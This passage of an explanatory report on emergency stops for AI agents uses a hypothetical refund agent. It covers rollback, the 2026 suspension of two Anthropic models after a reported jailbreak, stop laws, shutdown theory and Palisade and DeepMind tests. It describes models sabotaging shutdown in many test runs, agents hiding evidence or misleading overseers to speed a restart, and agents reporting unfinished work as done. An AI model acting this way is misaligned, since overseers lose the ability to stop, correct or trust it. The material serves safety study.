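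The shop can deal with the remaining doubt by restarting the agent in stages. It could first let the agent answer questions about parcels with the refund tool still blocked, then allow refunds that a person approves one by one, and finally remove the approvals but limit the number of refunds per hour. Any wrong refund would trigger the emergency stop again.

Restarting the agent in stages also shortens the downtime, which makes staff more willing to press the button. Checking 200 refunds against their orders at a minute each takes one person three hours and twenty minutes, but the agent might resume answering parcel questions after twenty minutes.

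### What to save and what to roll back

The engineers should copy all the evidence before they repair anything. If someone deletes the note first, it may be impossible to explain the two hundred refunds. The copy should include the memory, the instructions, the messages and photographs the agent read, every tool request and reply with its time, and the exact version and settings of the model. The gateway's log and the payment company's records are especially valuable because the agent couldn't edit them. Evidence may also be in unexpected places. OpenAI, for example, connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in through files the agents had stored on an outside account.

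Rolling back means returning a part of the system to an earlier version. The shop might restore last night's copy of the memory. A copy from just before the first wrong refund would be the wrong choice, because it would already contain the note. The engineers need to know when the agent wrote the note, so the memory should keep a dated history of its changes.

The shop shouldn't roll everything back to the same moment, though. If it also restored its refund records to last night's version, they would no longer show this morning's payments, and the agent could pay the same customers again. The shop can restore the agent's memory, instructions and settings to an earlier version, but it has to keep the records of payments and emails current, because the money and messages have already been sent.

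### Why the agent's own explanation isn't enough

The agent's own explanation of what went wrong is unreliable, even though asking for it seems the quickest way to investigate. The model keeps no record of the computation behind an earlier decision, so it writes its answer from whatever text the harness gives it now, which may include the bad note. The refund agent might reply that it was following the shop's policy on kettles, which would sound reasonable but repeat the original mistake.

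Such an answer is still useful as a lead. If it mentions the note, the engineers can remove the note and replay the messages. Some models also write out their reasoning before they act. A saved copy of that reasoning is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, although it may omit something that affected the decision.

The agent's assurance that it now understands the problem should count for even less, because Shapira and colleagues found agents reporting work as finished when it wasn't. The replays, payment records and corrected files are better grounds for a reset.

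### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two AI models. The case is a rare public example of a stop followed by a repair and a controlled reopening, though it involved models with many customers rather than one misbehaving agent.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It disabled both models for everyone.

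The government gave more than one reason for the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter imposing it cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos by getting around its safeguards. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the reported problems.

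Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers and says the bypass involved Fable 5, not Mythos 5. The researchers' prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. The company argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases of leading models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Anthropic had an obvious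 commercial interest in this argument, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

The repair needed before reopening depends on which of the government's reasons applies. Anthropic could block a single bypass, but that would do little if the problem was that foreign intelligence services might use a very capable model. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic therefore had to fix a problem the government had described only vaguely.

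The models returned in three steps:

- **26 June:** the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners" but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that it was unclear which steps had satisfied the government.
- **30 June:** the department withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick cited an official evaluation of the remaining risk of diversion, as Fox Business' *Trump admin lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.
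- **1 July:** Anthropic made Fable 5 available again to users worldwide.

By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier, which blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

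The 99% figure covers only that technique. Measuring it, like replaying the kettle messages with the note removed, tests one repair but can't find other faults. The government's conditions went further. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could also reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

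Several parts of this sequence match a machine's emergency stop. The halt had no expiry date, the company couldn't end it alone, and lifting the order didn't itself restart Fable 5. The staged return is also worth copying. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, because its users were a small group that the government had approved. A shop could likewise restart its agent first for a few customers whose cases staff can check.

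There was no standard, agreed in advance, for what would justify imposing or lifting the stop. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes, and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. That would favor Anthropic, but a published scale would at least let the two sides argue over the same evidence.

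### What laws require before a restart

The Commerce Department based the June order on a 2018 export control law, not a law about stopping AI. According to an expert whom Reuters cited, the department had never before used the power it relied on. Other experts doubted that the power covered models that customers use remotely. The official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and hadn't needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

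Few laws deal with stopping more directly. Perez surveyed forty documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and only seven contained binding requirements on stopping. None of the forty gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or how to resume. Perez regards the return of Fable and Mythos, in stages and on the basis of evidence, as the kind of reopening that existing provisions barely cover.

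The same gap appears in the main European, federal and Californian texts. The June order is in the last row for comparison.

| Provision | Who may stop the system | Grounds for stopping | Who may end the stop, and on what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | People assigned to oversee the system | No set threshold | No rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The organisation using the system, which must suspend it | Reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | No rule |
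| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | The US Secretary of Homeland Security, by an order to the company | A serious incident of a kind the bill defines | The Secretary or a court can reverse the order, but the bill has no test for restarting |
| California's recommendations | The state, by an order to the company | An emergency | No rule among the main recommendations |
| June 2026 export controls | The US Commerce Secretary | Risk of foreign military intelligence use | The Commerce Secretary, after an evaluation and commitments from Anthropic |

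Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". This covers the trigger and the safe state from the machine standard, but not the latch, the reset or the inspection, so a system that halted safely and restarted a minute later could arguably comply.

Article 26(5) comes closer to a lasting stop. An organisation that suspends a system under this provision must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, which gives outsiders a chance to investigate. But the provision doesn't require the organisation to wait for their answer before restarting the system.

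Both articles cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, so the refund agent would probably fall outside them. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would have begun for most such systems in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which for uses like hiring and credit would last until December 2027 at the latest.

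### The AI Kill Switch Act

The federal bill has much more detail about the stop. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists it as H.R. 9917, still in committee.

Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the rules would initially apply to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The shop would be far too small to qualify, but the company that provides its model might.

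The Secretary could order a shutdown, or a milder measure, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The grounds include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Loss of control is also grounds, but incidents during structured testing don't count. It is therefore uncertain whether the Secretary could have acted on the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time but had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming assumes.

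After an order, the company would have to notify users, confirm that it had obeyed, and preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data recorded while it was running). Preserving this data is a good start on an inspection, because it stops the company from deleting the evidence when it removes the fault. The government would then audit the company, but only to verify that it had followed the order, and nobody would have to find out why the system failed.

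The bill lets a company appeal the order but includes no procedure for restarting after a repair. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. These deadlines suit a company that thinks the order was wrong from the beginning. A company that accepts the order and spends three weeks repairing the fault would miss the first deadline long before it was ready to restart. The Secretary could presumably lift the order anyway, but the bill doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

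### California's proposed shutdown power

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 asked two California agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to require AI developers to have a kill switch. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement two years earlier. The order itself doesn't require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*), so it gives nobody the authority to stop or restart a system.

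The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, proposes that companies develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state would use this power when a company refuses to act. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut them down, and to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

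The recommendations also call for independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. If lawmakers required a new test after every emergency shutdown, the independent testers could do the job that ISO 13850 gives the person who inspects the machine. No such rule exists yet, the recommendations have no legal force, and the state's legislators can't propose new bills until they return on 7 December 2026. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law".

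## Why an agent might act against its own stop

An AI agent can have information about its emergency stop from its instructions, its logs or the text used to train its model, and that information can affect its choices. A mechanical press has no such information, so it runs the same way whether or not someone is about to hit its stop.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, to illustrate when an agent's goals affect whether it stops. MuZero's goals have no effect because it has no information about the people who could switch it off and no way of hindering them. An agent's goals do matter when it has both the information and the means. Tests such as *ShutdownMod* (2026) measure how current models behave, while the theory concerns which goals and beliefs would give any agent a reason to resist. In this theory, an agent "prefers" an outcome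 if it reliably chooses that outcome, whether or not it has any feelings about it.

### Why most goals favour staying on

An agent that has been switched off can't finish its work. In 2008 the researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation therefore helps a system achieve almost any goal, even if the system has no survival instinct. If the refund agent's only goal is to settle as many complaints as possible, blocking the supervisor's stop will let it settle more.

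The argument shows that staying on helps with most goals, which is weaker than showing that most agents will resist a stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that an agent may have several goals, and that respect for people's wishes could outweigh the rest. The argument is also weaker where a stop matters most, in preventing a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would defeat many of the agent's own goals too. But Thorstad is disputing claims about human extinction. Thorstad doesn't expect critics to deny that some future systems will probably resist a stop in some situations, and that is enough to worry a shop that could lose £4,000 an hour.

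Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to make the argument more precise in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They considered an agent that can shut down or carry on in a situation unlike any in its training. If a set of rewards makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to makes carrying on better, as long as the agent gives enough weight to the future. If the original and swapped rewards fit the training equally well, and the agent is equally likely to have learned either, it will favour shutting down at most half the time. This share approaches zero as the number of states the agent can keep returning to grows.

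Thorstad rejects the assumption that both are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one, and AI models also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly. The proof therefore doesn't show that real agents usually resist being stopped, only that good behaviour during training doesn't by itself guarantee good behaviour later.

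### The off-switch game

An agent can also have a reason to leave its stop alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the refund agent is about to pay a batch of refunds. It estimates an 80% chance that the batch is right, which would be worth 10 points to the shop, and a 20% chance that it is wrong, which would cost 20. Being switched off is worth nothing either way. If the supervisor always judges correctly, the choices compare as follows:

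*acting at once = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4*

*deferring = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8*

Deferring is worth more because the supervisor stops the bad batches and lets the good ones through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

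This works only if the stop carries information. If the supervisor pressed the button at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 2, and the agent would do better to act at once.

Real supervisors make mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that the supervisor chooses wrongly, whether by stopping a good batch or by allowing a bad one:

*deferring = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e*

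This is more than 4 only if *e* is below 1/3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But they also say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

An agent's confidence is a bigger problem than human error. An agent that is certain a batch is right expects that the supervisor's decision can only introduce a mistake, so any supervisor error rate above zero gives it a reason to bypass the stop. The refund agent could become this certain if it treats its bad note about kettles as settled policy, and it would then have the least reason to defer when it most needed to be stopped.

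Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also find this problem in agents that learn what a person wants from the person's choices. If the person sometimes errs, an agent that ignores its own uncertainty always evades supervision. They further find that training can make people look more error-prone than they are. Developers often ask people to pick the better of two answers, even when the people can't rank them. Someone forced to choose may pick differently the next day, and the agent will treat the change as a mistake.

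Designers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent with no idea what the shop wants would be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty makes the robot less valuable, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Adding a latch to the game

In the original game, a wrongful stop prevents one action, whereas a wrongful latching stop can prevent many.

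Assume a good batch leads to *k* periods of useful work, each worth 10 points, and a wrongful stop loses all of them. A bad batch still loses 20 points once, perhaps because the payment company would catch the next one. The supervisor decides once, with the same chance of error whether the batch is good or bad. The agent knows all these figures and cares only about the total points.

*acting at once = 8k − 4*

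*deferring = 8k × (1 − e) − 4e*

Deferring is now worth more only if:

*e < 1 / (2k + 1)*

| Periods that a wrongful stop lasts | Deferring pays if the supervisor errs less often than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time in 3 |
| 5 | 1 time in 11 |
| 10 | 1 time in 21 |
| 144 (a day of ten-minute runs) | 1 time in 289 |

A longer hold can therefore weaken an agent's reason to defer, much as a slow reset discourages staff from pressing the button. This effect depends on the harm happening once while the lost work keeps adding up. If a bad batch also subtracted 20 points in every period, *k* would cancel out and the threshold would return to 1/3.

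Inspecting a stopped agent quickly is better than letting the stop expire, because it shortens wrongful stops and leaves justified ones in place.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the game, which is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot could find out some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

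### What corrigibility asks for

The off-switch game concerns one decision about one switch. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues asked for more from a system that accepts correction, which they called "corrigible". As Thorstad lists their conditions, such a system should:

- tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
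- preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

Together, these conditions rule out defeating a stop without touching the button, for example by misleading the key holder or starting a sub-agent that ignores the stop.

An agent that can repair its stop can usually break it too, so the shop could ask its agents to report a broken stop and leave the repair to a person.

One way to pursue corrigibility is to make an agent indifferent to being switched off. Suppose the refund agent expects 50 points from continuing and none from stopping. The designer can add a correcting term that awards it 50 points whenever someone stops it, so it gains nothing by blocking the stop.

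But indifference meets only some of the listed requirements. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares and colleagues found that the robot was at best indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect or repair the stop. If a routine clean-up of old files would delete the stop record, the agent would have no reason to exclude that file.

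### Learning without learning to avoid interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error could start avoiding interruptions without planning to. Suppose it earns 10 points for finishing a large refund and 6 for finishing a small one. The supervisor interrupts half of the large refunds, which then earn nothing, and none of the small ones. If the agent averages the points it receives, it will value large refunds at 5 and switch to small ones.

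Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this problem in 2016 under the name safe interruptibility. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as something that temporarily forces the agent to act differently. They showed that "off-policy" learning methods can find the same best behaviour they would find without interruptions. These methods value a step by the best action that could follow it, even if the agent did something else. An agent using such a method would value large refunds at 10, because finishing them was the best available next action, and would keep working on them. The agent still has to finish some large refunds to learn what they are worth, so the result holds only if there is a limit on how often interruptions happen.

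The result covers learning from rewards, but the refund agent's model could learn about stop buttons from text without anyone ever interrupting it. In the off-switch game, a stop is evidence that the action was bad, but a safely interruptible agent learns nothing from the stop and still favours the same action afterwards. If the action was wrong, somebody has to correct the agent separately.

### What Thornley's theorems show

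Thornley presents three theorems that aim to show how hard it is to design a useful agent that leaves its shutdown button alone. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it.

An agent that prefers that nobody press the button will reliably try to prevent the press if its preferences are consistent, it thinks at least one step ahead, and it doesn't care either way about tampering in itself. An agent that prefers the opposite outcome will try to cause the press.

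The second theorem shows that useful agents will often have such preferences. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. Suppose it can also rank any short run against any long one, or treat them as equally good. If a short run with three facts is as good as a long run with three, a long run with four must be better than both. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs, at most six are ties, so in at least 30 the agent prefers either the short run or the long one, and so has a reason to influence the button.

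The third theorem concerns patience, meaning a willingness to give up something now for more later. A useful fact-finding agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. If it also treats a final step with no facts as adding nothing, it will give up the 50 facts when it can use the first step to prevent a shutdown and then find 101 at the second. More patient agents will give up more to prevent a shutdown. Making an agent impatient would make it less dangerous but also less useful, since most long tasks need early steps whose benefits come later.

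Thornley doubts that anyone could be sure the obvious solution, training an agent to dislike tampering, had worked. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it saw in training. For example, the refund agent might never edit the stop record but still send the key holder a misleading reassurance. The aversion might also be too weak to restrain the agent when it has an unusually good opportunity to tamper.

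Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it, but once its owner says to drop it, the dog would rather obey. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when told to. An order to stop is also evidence that something is wrong, which could change what the agent expects to happen if it continues.

This is a fair objection to treating Thornley's conclusions as a forecast, because an agent that reliably respects instructions doesn't meet the theorem's condition that the agent be indifferent to tampering. But the shop needs an emergency stop partly in case the agent's training hasn't worked as intended.

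### Preferences that ignore how long a run lasts

Thornley's own remedy, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give the agent preferences only between runs of the same length. The agent prefers making three paperclips to two if both runs last two steps, but has no preference between a one-step run and a two-step run, however many paperclips each produces. Its preferences are incomplete, so the argument about the 36 pairs no longer applies.

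Suppose people want to shut down an agent that cares only about paperclips. Resisting costs it one paperclip at the first step but makes a second step more likely:

| Choice | If stopped after one step | If stopped after two steps | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

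An ordinary agent would resist shutdown because resisting yields more paperclips on average. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each of the two run lengths, and allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at either length, so it doesn't resist. It won't give up anything just to make a longer run more likely, a property Thornley calls neutrality.

The proof requires that an agent give something up to resist shutdown, and Thornley argues that it nearly always does, even if only time or computing power. One exception is an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site. Having several stops in different places would make such an accident less serious.

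Another exception is an agent that treats surviving its own resistance as evidence that it is powerful. It may then expect ten paperclips at the second step instead of two, so resisting looks better for the longer run and neutrality no longer settles the choice. Thornley expects such agents to put very little into resisting, and so to have little chance of succeeding.

Sub-agents are a further difficulty. Thornley points out that an exact copy of a neutral agent is also neutral, but the shop's sub-agents may run on different models and so may not be neutral.

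Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform worse. In a simple grid game, an agent collects coins and can make the game longer by stepping on a button. A neutral agent is as likely to play the short game as the long one. If the short game offers one coin and the long one 100, a neutral agent averages about 50, while an ordinary agent steps on the button and collects 100.

The training results don't answer this objection. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen and colleagues trained game-playing agents to be neutral. In unfamiliar games, these agents scored 11% and 18% higher on "usefulness" than ordinary agents trained by the same two methods. A language model reached the maximum usefulness score and was almost fully neutral. But the score compares an agent only with the best result for the length of game it played, so it ignores coins lost by choosing a shorter game.

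For the refund agent this loss may be small, because the scheduler, not the agent, sets how long it stays in service. A different drawback may matter more. Thornley shows that neutral agents can still give up gains now for larger ones later, by giving every possible run length equal weight, whatever its probability. Suppose one option earns $1 now, and another earns nothing now but $3 at the second step. The agent picks the $3 option even if there is a 99% chance that someone will stop it first, which makes that option worth only three cents on average. Designers can give the run lengths different weights during training, but the agent won't adjust those weights as the odds of a stop change.

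### Putting the stop above every task

Benavoli and colleagues start from the simpler idea of rewarding the agent for obeying the stop. The reward has to depend on the instruction, so that stopping is good when a person has ordered it and bad when nobody has. If it doesn't, the agent might block a stop or cause one.

No fixed reward for obeying a stop is large enough for every case. If obeying is worth 100 points and each refund is worth 10, a queue of eleven refunds is worth more than obeying. An infinite reward wouldn't work either, because adding 5 or 50 points for a task to infinity gives the same total, so the agent couldn't tell good work from bad.

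Their solution is a strict order of priority. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the stop instruction and considers the task's value only to break ties, so no number of refunds can outweigh a stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a similar ranking, which puts deferring to people and keeping the switch working above the task. Its main theorem covers a single step. The paper also proves that a corrigible agent isn't necessarily beneficial, since it can accept every correction and still do harmful work.

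Strict priority is hard to combine with uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk. They consider "shut down when told" clearer and easier to apply. But if the rule also required the refund agent to keep its stop working, the agent could spend all day checking for one-in-a-million faults and never pay a refund.

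Benavoli and colleagues leave to later work how to build such priorities into a real system. They think the priorities would be hard to learn from examples, because an agent trained mostly on cases where people wanted a shutdown might learn to shut itself down. Their model also leaves out time, so it doesn't show whether an agent might prepare in advance to influence a later stop.

### Giving an AI the goal of being switched off

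In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer considers making shutdown the AI's main goal. Its ordinary work would be a secondary goal, which it would pursue only if it couldn't switch itself off.

Left to itself, such an AI would stop. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design of this kind as fairly safe but not very useful. Conitzer therefore puts the off switch behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable AI could cross, with a much stronger barrier around both. For instance, the designers could set up a public website that switches the AI off as soon as the AI visits it. If the AI gained unrestricted access to the web, it could reach its main goal at once and would not need to use that access for anything else.

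Conitzer raises many objections to the idea. The AI might shut itself down destructively, or first create other AIs to make sure it stays off. An AI trained to complete every goal it receives might put off the shutdown until it has finished its other work. Designers also have to predict every dangerous ability and provide a way to the switch for each.

The idea doesn't suit the refund agent. Misreading a note about kettles takes no dangerous ability, so the agent would never reach the switch. If a supervisor had to press the button instead, an agent with this goal would have a reason to pay wrong refunds until the supervisor pressed it.

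### When a stopped agent can run again

A latching stop with a key-only reset lies between a brief interruption and a permanent shutdown. Most of the theory covers only one of these:

| Result or proposal | What happens after the stop |
|---|---|
| Off-switch game | The game ends |
| Corrigibility | Programmers may alter the system, but no condition covers who may restart it |
| Safe interruptibility | The agent resumes and keeps learning |
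| Thornley's theorems and remedy | The run ends for good |
| Strict priority for the stop | Nothing further, because the model covers a single instruction |
| Goal of being switched off | People may restart the AI, which Conitzer thinks might be reasonable if they study what happened first |

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, the AI either acts alone or asks for oversight. The original game is a special case in which "off" is a state the AI can never leave.

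The possibility of a restart could make an agent less likely to resist a stop, because it loses less from a day's halt than from a permanent one. But the agent could also try to influence the reset. By the reasoning of Thornley's first theorem, an agent that prefers to be running has a reason to make the reset happen sooner, perhaps by hiding evidence from the inspection or leaving a reassuring note for the key holder. An agent that aims to be off has a reason to prevent the reset.

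A restart also creates a gap in Thornley's remedy. The agent's neutrality about run length applies if it treats a held stop as the end of its run. But if it treats the hold as a pause within a longer run, the stop may not change the run's length, and the agent can then prefer a run without the pause. Designers who use this remedy would have to train the agent on held stops and resets as well as final shutdowns.

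An agent may have a reason to resist even a very short stop if people plan to change the agent before restarting it. Suppose the refund agent's goal has become paying refunds on kettles, and the supervisor plans to delete the note and add a rule against such refunds. The agent would lose only a few minutes of work during the stop, but it would pay far fewer kettle refunds after the change.

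## What tests show about agents and shutdown

In theory, an AI agent can have reasons to resist a stop and reasons to accept one. When researchers tested current models, the models interfered with a shutdown in almost every run of some tests and stopped almost every time in others.

Results differ partly because the tests measure different things. Compliance tests measure whether an agent stops when told to. Interference tests measure whether an agent acts against a stop within its reach. Enforcement tests check whether a stop outside the agent's reach holds, whatever the agent does.

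For the refund agent, a chat message from the supervisor would test compliance, a stop record in a folder the agent can edit would test interference, and a gateway that refuses the agent's requests would test enforcement. An agent can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, it might ignore every chat message but still be unable to pay a refund once the gateway blocks it.

### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

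Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety research group, published the largest study of interference in 2025 and revised it in 2026. They ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. According to Perez, some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow it.

In the experiment Thorstad describes, researchers gave each model a list of maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. A model that complied would make the request anyway and leave the task unfinished. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems. The shutdown mechanism was in the same computing environment as the model, so the experiment tested whether the model would interfere with it.

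The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when their instructions didn't cover it. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think the shutdown was anything but an interruption.

The researchers then told the models in the user's message to comply with a shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they added that Grok 4 should allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, the rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% only when they wrote that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

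The position of the instruction mattered as well as its wording. Developers usually put standing rules in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, notes in a write-up of a replication that the study found more resistance with the instruction in the system prompt than in the user's message. This could explain why the highest rate Perez reports is above the 72% in Thorstad's account. The shop would probably put "stop when told" in the refund agent's system prompt too, and it would need to test whether the rule works there.

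### Was the model confused or unwilling?

Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the models might simply have been unsure which instruction took priority. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how they rebuilt the experiment and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times for each version of the instructions.

One study used a stricter measure than Palisade. It counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was the request that would shut it down, so a model that did something else first would fail even if it then complied.

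| What the instructions said about shutdown | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

In the other 93% of runs, the model often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work instead of sabotaging the shutdown. Some failures were misunderstandings in which the model did nothing because it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. The clearer instructions therefore told it what to do as well as what to prioritize.

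The model's written reasoning also suggested that it was treating the situation as a possible puzzle. In a third of the failed runs without any advance instruction, the reasoning included the possibility that the warning was part of the real challenge. The share was 89% among the smaller number of failures that occurred after the model had been told to comply.

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. The DeepMind researchers concluded that the experiment was better evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions than of models pursuing survival for its own sake. They didn't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Even 1,000 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, by the same calculation used for the shop's 30 clean replays.

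While the DeepMind researchers were preparing their reply, Palisade published a follow-up in which it also tried clearer wording and still found some resistance. The DeepMind researchers ran Palisade's wording in their own experiment and confirmed that it was less effective than theirs. They considered both sets of results compatible with a mild preference for staying on, but thought the experiment too sensitive to wording to measure one. They didn't test Grok 4, the model that kept resisting after Palisade's clearer instructions, so their results don't show whether their wording would have stopped it.

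A participant in a week-long BlueDot project later repeated the experiment on o4-mini, using Palisade's code and measure. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. With DeepMind's wording, resistance fell to zero. These results support Palisade's original observation and DeepMind's remedy, though for only one model.

Readers of the DeepMind post disputed its interpretation. One argued that a model could recognise that staying on helps with its task and still obey an explicit order, in which case the order would hide the reasoning without removing it. Another thought the original instructions were clear enough, because a person told during a maths quiz to let someone take their pen wouldn't hide the pen. One of the researchers instead compared the test to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking a key will end the game early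 may assume that getting round the warning is part of the game.

The dispute matters a great deal for predicting the goals of future models, but it matters less to the shop, because an agent can keep paying refunds whether it misunderstands its instructions or resists shutdown. Clear instructions are worth writing, but the supervisor is most likely to need the stop when an instruction has turned out to be unclear. The refund agent went wrong because of a three-word note that had seemed clear enough when the agent wrote it.

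### A robot dog with a red button

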